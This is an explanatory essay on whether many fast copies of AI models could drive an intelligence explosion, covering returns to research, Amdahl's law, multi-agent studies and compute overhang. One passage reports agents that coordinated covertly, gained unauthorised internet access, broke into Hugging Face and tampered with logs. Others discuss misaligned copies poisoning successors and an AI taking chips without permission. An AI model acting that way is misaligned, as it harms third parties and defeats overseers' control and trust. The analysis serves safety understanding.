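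Eth and Davidson measure the balance with a number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. A doubling here can come from better AIs as well as from running twice as many on the same chips. When AIs do all the research, the time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is

2^(1/r) / 2

The top of the fraction is how much more research the next doubling requires, and the 2 underneath is the doubled workforce. If r is 1, the two cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress slows down if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. The first doubling in the table takes one month.

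| Doubling | Days, if r = 0.7 | Days, if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | 73 |

Software becomes about 30 times better in under a year even in the slowing case, and in ten weeks in the accelerating case. In the accelerating case, the formula would then fit an infinite number of further doublings into about eight days. But r would have to fall below 1 long before that, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do.

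The historical estimates of r that Eth and Davidson collected range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. For AI software as a whole, they first estimate a range of 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which may explain some of their success. Within that range, progress could either slow down or speed up.

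### A workforce of millions

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is possible and that governments should prepare for one. The group included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm their earlier study. But its co-authors include people who run research at the companies concerned, and it contains more recent estimates.

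Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low end of two million far exceeds the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

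The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current AI. It also counts the tokens from an eight-hour run as a full day of expert work, whether or not the run achieved what an expert would have. Eth and Davidson earlier considered a much less favourable case, in which the first such systems need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until someone made them more efficient.

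To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, the 2026 paper uses a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the size of the research workforce. The exponent λ describes how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. When AIs do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A rises whenever λ is larger than β. The paper takes its values from a study by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of the ratio λ/β, called r, lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, about the current pace, progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months.

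An average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues say that additional researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. The uncertainty in r matters more, because the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1, where progress would slow down. The paper also discusses possible limits from experiments, data, long training runs and tasks that AIs cannot do, and describes the evidence as mixed.

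These numbers are also hard to use for judging the danger of copies alone. The estimates of r measure how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. The toy model is about how much less it takes to run one, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the returns are similar. Training improvements also produce new models with new weights. Speeding up a model without changing what it has learned can double its efficiency a few times, but the savings run out once the code uses the chips well. A long software explosion would therefore need new models, which copies of the old one would build.

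The paper's account of the consequences supports Hutter's point that differences in speed are what matter. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI and might keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

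### Whether a faster model poses an alignment problem of its own

A sceptic could accept every number so far and point out that none of them is evidence that a faster model pursues new goals. A heavier lorry makes a careless driver's accidents worse without making the driver more careless. On this view, running an AI faster, like giving it money or internet access, is a reason to take more care over alignment and perhaps to limit the AI's power in the meantime, but it poses no alignment problem of its own. If the copies build a misaligned successor, the sceptic would say that the new training caused the misalignment.

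The sceptic is right about where the flaw comes from, but alignment is always a matter of degree in practice, and how aligned a model needs to be depends on how much people run it. Take again the model that gets around a restriction once in a million tasks. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a developer would need to see about three million tasks without an incident, which is feasible. To be as confident that a million copies would together cause no more than one incident in 27 years, the developer would need to see three trillion, which would keep all million copies busy for 82 years. Ordinary testing can therefore establish that one copy is safe enough but not that a million are, even though the flaw is the same size in both cases.

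Testing one copy may also miss what many do together. Chan and colleagues cite an incident from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on computer security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their activity. The incident does not show that running in large numbers changed the agents' goals, and better isolation might have prevented it, but testing a single agent could not have revealed the coordination.

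Speed and numbers also reduce the time people have to respond. The sceptic blames a misaligned successor on its training, but a large workforce of copies would make successors arrive much sooner. Salib's reasons for an AI to hold back would not slow this down, because the company, not the AI, would decide to build the next model. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of the systems that follow. Copies that had learned to prefer convincing results to true ones might choose their successor's training data and judge its tests. At ten times the present pace, the people in charge would have about five weeks to find a problem they now have a year to find.

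## The case that bottlenecks keep the gains small, and what has been measured

Sceptics doubt that a large workforce of copies would make AI research ten times faster. They expect discoveries to get harder, and steps that can't be sped up to delay the rest of the work. Most of their arguments date from before anyone could run a hundred AI agents on one project. Researchers have since tested groups of agents of many sizes. Adding copies greatly improved results on some kinds of work and worsened them on others.

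### Arguments against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could reach human ability, but doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. Even something that doubled every two years would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and rapid growth seldom lasts. He gives the example of a 1960 model that projected from past growth that the world's population, now about eight billion, would become infinite in 2026.

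Thorstad argues that research gets harder over time because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

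The chip example also supports the case for large gains. Chips kept improving for four decades because the industry added researchers and money faster than the problems got harder, and copying an AI is a much quicker way to add researchers. The returns parameter r measures whether research effort grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty, and estimates of r fall on both sides of that threshold.

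Thorstad expects people to run AIs on faster and more numerous machines, but thinks this is unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. But some of those gains look small because of the scale used to measure them. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. And for most of the period from 1972 to 2022, the extra transistors ran programs that could not do research.

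His argument is strongest against growth that must continue through many cycles. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A hardware overhang would produce its gain in one step, and going from one copy to a million could matter for safety even if it didn't lead to a singularity.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines an equation from Bostrom's book:

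rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Suppose a system does all the work itself, so that its optimisation power equals its intelligence, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 after ten years. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may instead rise with intelligence, as the system uses up the easy improvements. If recalcitrance equals intelligence, intelligence grows by only 1 a year and reaches 11 after ten years.

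Benthall examines prediction, which many other abilities depend on, to see what might resist improvement in practice. His ideal predictor gives each hypothesis a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem as data come in. The system can make this calculation more accurate until it is exact, and can find faster methods up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting probabilities, because these are whatever it believed before it saw any data. Any further improvement has to come from more hardware or better data, and how hard these are to get depends on the world outside the system.

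Benthall says the argument is not decisive. The limits he identifies could lie far above human ability, and he doesn't estimate how far. He concludes that a system trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and better data. For hardware overhang, this conclusion matters more than the limits, because in an overhang the hardware already exists.

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, objects to a different part of Bostrom's account. Bostrom thinks a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could become powerful enough to take over, perhaps within weeks, which would require it to innovate faster than everyone else put together. Hanson regards intelligence as many separate abilities. He therefore thinks a broadly capable system needs thousands of good components, and he sees no single place where one team could improve them all.

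Large language models have weakened this objection, since one training run can improve a model at law, chemistry and programming together. A company that can run millions of AI researchers may also no longer be a small part of the world's research effort. But its rivals own many chips too, and Hanson's argument still applies to the race between them, because better software speeds up everyone who can get it.

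Hanson also thinks that good software ideas usually can't be used until hardware is cheap enough to run them. If so, large overhangs should be rare. He makes an exception for brain emulations because one that almost works is of little use, so the first one that works could bring a sudden gain.

### Amdahl's law

These arguments are about growth over many rounds of improvement. For a single project, Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the gain from adding copies:

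S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

S is how many times faster the project goes, p is the share of the work that copies can divide among themselves, and N is the number of copies.

Suppose the chemist's model needs 100 hours of reasoning to explain why a battery fails. It spends 90 of them checking candidate explanations, work that copies could split, and the other ten working through the results in order, which only one copy can do. Ten copies finish in 19 hours, about 5.3 times as fast as one. A thousand copies finish in ten hours and five minutes, 9.9 times as fast. However many copies run, the job takes at least ten hours, so the gain never exceeds tenfold. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic, taken from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that one component that is hard to improve can hold back a whole process of self-improvement.

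One copy running ten times as fast also finishes in ten hours, because the speed-up shortens the indivisible part too. No number of slower copies could finish sooner. Ten copies at the faster speed would need only 1.9 hours. A processor that is ten times as fast can also run ten slow copies by switching between them, so a tenfold gain in serial speed is worth at least as much as ten copies, and usually more. Spare chips, however, mostly make it possible to run more copies rather than faster ones.

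Amdahl's law assumes that coordinating copies takes no time. Suppose instead that every copy adds six minutes of messages, which the others have to read before the project can continue. The project would finish fastest with thirty copies, in 16 hours. A thousand copies would take 110 hours, longer than one copy working alone.

The law also assumes that the amount of work is fixed. A chemist with a thousand unrelated battery failures to explain could give one to each of a thousand copies and get nearly a thousand times as much done as with one copy.

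Reasoning is only part of most projects. To find out whether a new electrolyte lasts, someone has to build a battery and charge and discharge it hundreds of times, which can take months. If such tests take up half of a one-year project, infinitely fast reasoning would only double its pace. More copies could design more batteries to test side by side, but each battery would take as long as before to wear out. Collecting data can also cause delays because, as Benthall notes, a system has to interact with whatever it is studying to learn more about it. Waiting for people to give approval or answer questions causes further delays.

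Experiments in AI research run on chips, so having more chips speeds up both the experiments and the AI's reasoning. If the number of chips is fixed, each chip used to run another copy of the AI is unavailable for experiments. Adding chips requires mines, factories and power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

### Many attempts at one problem

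The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same problem and keep any right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a problem has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. These figures can mislead when the 5% is an average over many problems. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on half of the problems, and never on the others, also averages 5%, but a million copies would still solve only half.

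In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated attempts at fixing real software faults. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one working fix for 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43%. The model's weights stayed the same, so on this test running more copies achieved what one might have expected only from a better model.

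The result depended on having software tests to pick out the fixes that worked. When Brown and his colleagues had no automatic check and chose an answer by majority vote or another model's ratings, the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts. An imperfect check also limits the gain. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is right, and a check passes every right answer but also one in a hundred wrong ones. About half of the answers that pass will be wrong, however many copies run.

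A machine-checked proof is a much stricter check. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of AI systems that write programs with such proofs, compares two ways of using more computing power: letting one system continue, or starting a second, independent copy. With GPT-5, it was better to let an agent working step by step continue until it had called the model about 22 times, and then to start a second copy. For a team of agents that split each proof into smaller goals, the switch came at about 1,200 calls. A long chain of reasoning can get stuck, and in this case dividing the problem delayed the point at which starting again was better.

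### Small teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total number of steps. There were four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the other three, the agents debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The table gives each team's score relative to a single agent's.

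| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software faults | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news and company filings one after another and covered too little. A team could search them all at once, and teams with a coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63%. Making a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. Teams assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, and the messages between them used up part of the budget.

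Kim and colleagues also found that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures count the extra work that coordination failures cause. But teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

Across all the tasks, extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45%. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the statistical effect behind this rule disappears after a standard correction for related results. When Kim and colleagues checked the rule, it predicted correctly in 15 of 16 cases whether the best team would beat a single agent, but each case used only 20 tasks.

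Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. Each team consisted of three agents built from the same model: one talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. On average, the teams' success rate was 28 percentage points lower than a single agent's, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44 points. The teams did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The rule had predicted that the teams would win two of the comparisons they lost.

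Yang and Shi report that the agent that planned the teams' work never saw the technical descriptions of the tools, and that about three quarters of its orders to change the database did not go through exactly as written. They built a fix but did not repeat the main experiment with it, so some of the 28 points may reflect a badly designed team. The result still shows that dividing a job among copies can do harm when one of them lacks information the others have.

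Both studies limited how much computing the teams could use. That limit makes sense for a company deciding how to use the chips it has, but in an overhang extra copies come with extra chips. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the teams at best matched a single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) let total computing grow with the number of agents. Between one and eight agents, all running the same model, took turns discussing a question for three rounds, and the first agent then wrote the answer. With models of about 70 billion weights, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the number of agents grew. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Li and colleagues padded the conversations to the same length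 with filler text, so longer discussion does not explain the fall.

Each of those scores is based on only 17 questions asked three times, and the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51. A larger drop on one set of reasoning questions is less likely to be due to chance: Llama 3.1 70B's score fell 27 percentage points when the number of agents rose from one to eight. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights did not benefit from working with other agents, and they got worse as more were added.

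A pool of AI agents can grow without performing worse if the system keeps notes on each agent's weaknesses. In *MonoScale* (2026), a controlling model passes each task to agents in a pool. Simply adding agents made the results erratic, even with Gemini 3 Pro as the controlling model. In another test, on very difficult questions, a smaller controlling model scored 11.7% with three agents and no notes, and 19.9% with ten agents and notes on their weaknesses. Some of that gain comes from the notes rather than the extra agents.

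None of these experiments settles what the strongest models of late 2026 could do in a team, because Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, and Yang and Shi used small ones. Stronger models might coordinate better, but they would also leave less for teammates to improve.

### Large teams writing software

The coding company Cursor has tested much larger groups. In January 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) described running hundreds of agents on one software project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each had to lock while editing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Amdahl's law gives the same result if between 30% and 47% of the work can't be divided among agents. Even a million agents would then get no more than about three times as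 much done as one.

When Lin's team replaced the locks with a looser system, the agents, which had no leader, avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The team then had some agents plan the work and create tasks, others carry them out without having to coordinate, and another judge at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents could now work on the same code at once, and in close to a week they wrote more than a million lines of a web browser.

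The million lines are weak evidence of useful output, since Lin gives no comparison with a smaller team and no measure of how well the browser works. But the change of roles shows that better organisation can increase the divisible share of a project, which raises Amdahl's limit on the speedup.

A month later, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini described a project with a clearer measure of success. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code people write into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

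As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, and all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so fifteen of them added nothing. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an existing compiler he knew to be reliable, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed, the new compiler had miscompiled something in that selection, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files.

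The extra agents became useful without any change to the model, because Carlini found a way to divide the work and check the parts. He could do this only because a working compiler already existed. A team inventing something new may have nothing to compare it with. Carlini also stresses that the check has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and said it resembled "a competent textbook implementation" more than experimental research, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. The agents' compiler generated less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fully fix this. The copies did a great deal of competent work in a field with well-known solutions,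 but they did not produce a better kind of compiler.

### What faster serving would add

A direct test of speed would give an unchanged model the same tasks and the same deadline at two serving speeds. Kim and colleagues matched the number of steps, and Yang and Shi limited tokens. Neither study measured what an agent could do in a fixed number of hours, so neither can show how much a faster chip would help.

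Carlini's figures allow a rough estimate of the speedup one project would have gained from faster writing. His agents wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks. If all sixteen worked throughout, each averaged about 7 tokens a second. At a serving speed of 50 tokens a second, the low end for commercial services, writing would have taken about 15% of their time. The rest would have gone to reading, compiling, testing and waiting. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast writing would have made the project only about 1.2 times as fast. The gain would have been larger if the agents were idle for part of the two weeks, and faster chips would also have shortened the reading.

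Carlini also saved time by letting the agents run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, since they would otherwise spend hours on testing. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could tell whether its own changes had broken anything. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the files. For this kind of work, shortening the tests may help more than speeding up the model.

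Speed is much more valuable when the whole task is reasoning, as in the seven minutes the chemist's model spends on one question. But even with a faster chip, a chain of reasoning ten times as long may not be the best use of those minutes. For the step-by-step agent in *WybeCoder*, after about 22 calls, starting a fresh attempt became better than continuing. A faster chip could fit that attempt into the same time, but so could running more copies on ordinary chips.

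### Quantity, quality and better models

Sceptics sometimes say that running more copies of a model adds quantity but not quality. OpenAI got from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by training a new model, and ten copies of GPT-3 would not have been an adequate substitute. Carlini's project, which gave the same task to successive models, supports this. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6's could. Carlini doesn't say whether the rest of the setup stayed the same, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

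Lin also found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 also planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. Better training and more copies can reinforce each other. Li and colleagues found that only their larger models could benefit from teammates.

More attempts or more agents can improve the quality of the final answer even when the model is unchanged. Repeated attempts raised the share of software faults a model fixed from 15.9% to 56%, and a team of agents did far better at financial analysis than a single agent given the same number of steps. These gains came from finding answers that the model could already produce some of the time, or from exploring more of the problem than one agent could. They don't extend to problems on which every attempt fails for the same reason.

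Bostrom described such problems in *Superintelligence* as having many parts that depend on one another and steps that can't be checked separately. He thought a loosely organised group might have to make itself more intelligent before it could solve them, while a mind of higher quality, and perhaps a much faster one, could solve them. The failures in Minecraft and on the Linux kernel fit part of this description. But Carlini got the Linux work moving again by finding a new way to divide it, so a problem may belong in this class only until someone finds a way to divide it.

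Copies should therefore help most where success is easy to test. This is true of much of the research that makes AI more capable, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a program faster or raises a score, although the experiments may be slow. Alignment research has few easy tests of success, so copies may speed it up less. Copies are also well suited to cyberattacks, because an attacker usually knows at once when an attempt has worked and may need only one success.

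## How much computing power stands ready, and whether a pause adds to it

After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run many copies of it, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many.

### From a training run to a number of copies

To produce one token, a neural network uses each of its active weights in one multiplication and one addition. (The active weights are the ones used for a given token, which in many large models are only part of the total.) Running a model with N active weights therefore takes about 2N operations per token. Training also requires calculating how each weight should change, which takes about another 4N operations per token, for a total of about 6N. Training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

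A cluster that does this in time T performs 6ND/T operations a second. Dividing by the cost of running gives the number of tokens a second that the cluster could process with the finished model:

(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

The number of copies a training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size. A larger model takes more computing power to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes a proportionally larger cluster.

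Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. Its cluster could then process about 7 million tokens a second, enough to run about 140,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. If the company had used twice as many chips and finished in 50 days, it could run about 280,000 copies.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) starts from the chips instead. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, and one H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second from the finished model if it serves many requests at once. The whole cluster could therefore run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each. By the formula above, a cluster that fast could train on 20 trillion tokens in about two weeks. The number of copies is so high because Meta used a very large cluster to train a fairly small model.

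The slides *AI accelerating AI progress* describe a much larger training run, in which an imagined system able to do all AI research is trained with 3 × 10²⁷ operations over four months. Running that system would take about 7 trillion operations per token, so the training cluster could process about 40 million tokens a second, enough for 800,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The slides add that the first such system might need far more computation per answer, for example because it has to write many answers and pick the best.

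### Why the real number differs

The formula assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, but they usually don't. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can process many tokens at once. When the model generates text, the chip spends much of its time reading from memory. If a cluster reached 40% of its theoretical speed in training but only 10% when running the model, the 140,000 copies in the illustration would fall to 35,000.

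Long documents and long tasks reduce the number further. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token so it doesn't have to process the text again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. The weights take up 500 gigabytes. The stored results take up 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens of text and about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. At every step, the chips read the weights once for all the conversations they are handling, but they read each conversation's stored results separately. With about 110 conversations of 128,000 tokens each, the stored results take as long to read as the weights, and every further conversation adds to the delay.

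Epoch AI then estimated how much text the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run this model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate allows for the gap between theoretical and measured speeds, and it assumes each request produces 1,000 tokens at a speed of at least 35 tokens a second. The last column shows the total divided by that minimum speed.

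| Text read per request | Tokens written per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Coding agents often work with the longer texts, so the bottom rows apply to them better than the top one. But the fortyfold fall is probably too large for them, because the estimate treats every request as new, and an agent that takes many steps on one task can keep most of its stored results from one step to the next.

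Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, also complicates the calculation. The model has to write those attempts during training. If a company used as much computing for this as for the original 20 trillion tokens, and still wanted to finish in 100 days, it would need twice the chips and could afterwards run twice as many copies. However, models trained this way tend to reason at length before they answer. If each task took ten times as many tokens, the 280,000 copies would finish only as many tasks a day as 28,000 copies that answered briefly. But the longer reasoning might let them do the tasks better, or do some that brief answers never could, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they can do.

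### How many AI workers a company could run

In late 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the speed of those chips and, separately, on the number of messages ChatGPT sends.

The harder step is to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could have run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available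 computing power by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

Most of this uncertainty comes from converting computing power into a number of workers, not from counting chips. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's total stock runs from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents, less than a factor of two, while the interval for workers spans a factor of 750. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers depends on the same kind of conversion. Both worker estimates apply only to tasks that the models can do at all, and Epoch warns that GPT-5 could not have replaced 7 million employees.

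The *Compute Forecast* written for the scenario *AI 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. At 500 words a second each, those copies would produce more text than all the world's Blackwell chips could have produced on the longest requests in the table above. Each copy would also run at several times the top speeds that Erdil calculated for Llama 3 70B. The forecast assumes that AI researchers will first have made models much more efficient.

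Companies run far fewer agents for their own research. Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If every agent had written 50 tokens a second without a break, they would have produced about 130 billion tokens a day, less than 1% of what Epoch estimated OpenAI was producing a year earlier. The two companies differ, and agents read a lot as well as write, but neither difference probably explains such a large gap.

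OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The August figure is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each researcher.

A shortage of chips can explain only part of this modest use. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, which limits how many agents one researcher can supervise. If a later model could do the same work without supervision, the company could run far more copies of it without buying more chips. This would be a hardware overhang in AI Impacts' sense.

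### Whether customers have already used up the spare capacity

Few of these chips sit idle until a better model arrives. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and its own research and training. It kept its chips in use even as its supply grew to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of that year, 17 times as many as two years earlier.

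Demand has been growing faster than supply. The number of tokens that AI providers process has risen about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, the computing power needed per token would have to fall by about two-thirds every year to keep the shortage from getting worse. This comparison is rough because the token counts mix large models with small ones. But there are other signs of a shortage. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times.

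The overhang remains, because a busy chip can still run a new model if its owner gives up the chip's current work. OpenAI could move the half of its computing power that serves users to its own research without asking anyone, though it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. A company might accept that loss if the new model's work were valuable enough. Epoch AI calculates that an hour of a software engineer's debugging costs $50 to $100, and that the same work would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. At those prices, running a model that could do most of an engineer's job would be a far more valuable use of chips than many current ones.

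Much computing power also lies outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. A rich developer can rent some of it, as Anthropic did when it rented an entire data centre from its rival xAI. But developers can absorb this existing supply only once. Two leaders that began with 20% of the world's supply, and grew a third faster than the rest of the industry, would hold about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as factories made new chips.

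A tight market is more of an obstacle for an AI acting without permission. The AI would have to outbid paying customers or take over chips already in use, and the owners of those chips would soon notice the slowdown.

Making a model more efficient to run can create a new overhang after customers have used up the old one. Suppose engineers find a way to run a model on half as many chips. The other half are idle at first. But running the model now costs less, which makes new uses worthwhile, and customers gradually fill the chips again. With demand growing tenfold a year, an improvement that arrived over twelve months would leave almost no chips idle. If AI systems found the same improvement in a week, the company would have a lot of spare computing power for some months and could use it to run more AI researchers.

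### An overhang measured after the fact

Nobody can measure how much better the software for today's chips could be, because nobody has written it yet, but in chess enough time has passed to measure how much software for older computers could have improved. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) found that the slowest computer on which modern software could play at that level was a 100 MHz personal computer of a type already available in 1994. Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, reports that the modern program, Stockfish 8, has a rating of 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 PC.

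Hippke estimates the overhang in chess at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. In 1997, only one machine, owned by one company, could beat the world champion, but an ordinary home computer of that year could have done so with the software of 2020.

Chess players saw no sudden jump, because programmers found the improvements over more than two decades, while hardware was also getting faster. Even a very large overhang of this kind could therefore have no abrupt effect, unless someone finds many of the improvements at once. Nobody in 1997 could have known how large the overhang was. Hippke suggests that future software may use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better, but that extrapolates from a single game. Chess programs based on neural networks also coped worse with slow hardware than classical ones did, so the result may not carry over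 well to language models.

### Whether a pause makes the later jump larger

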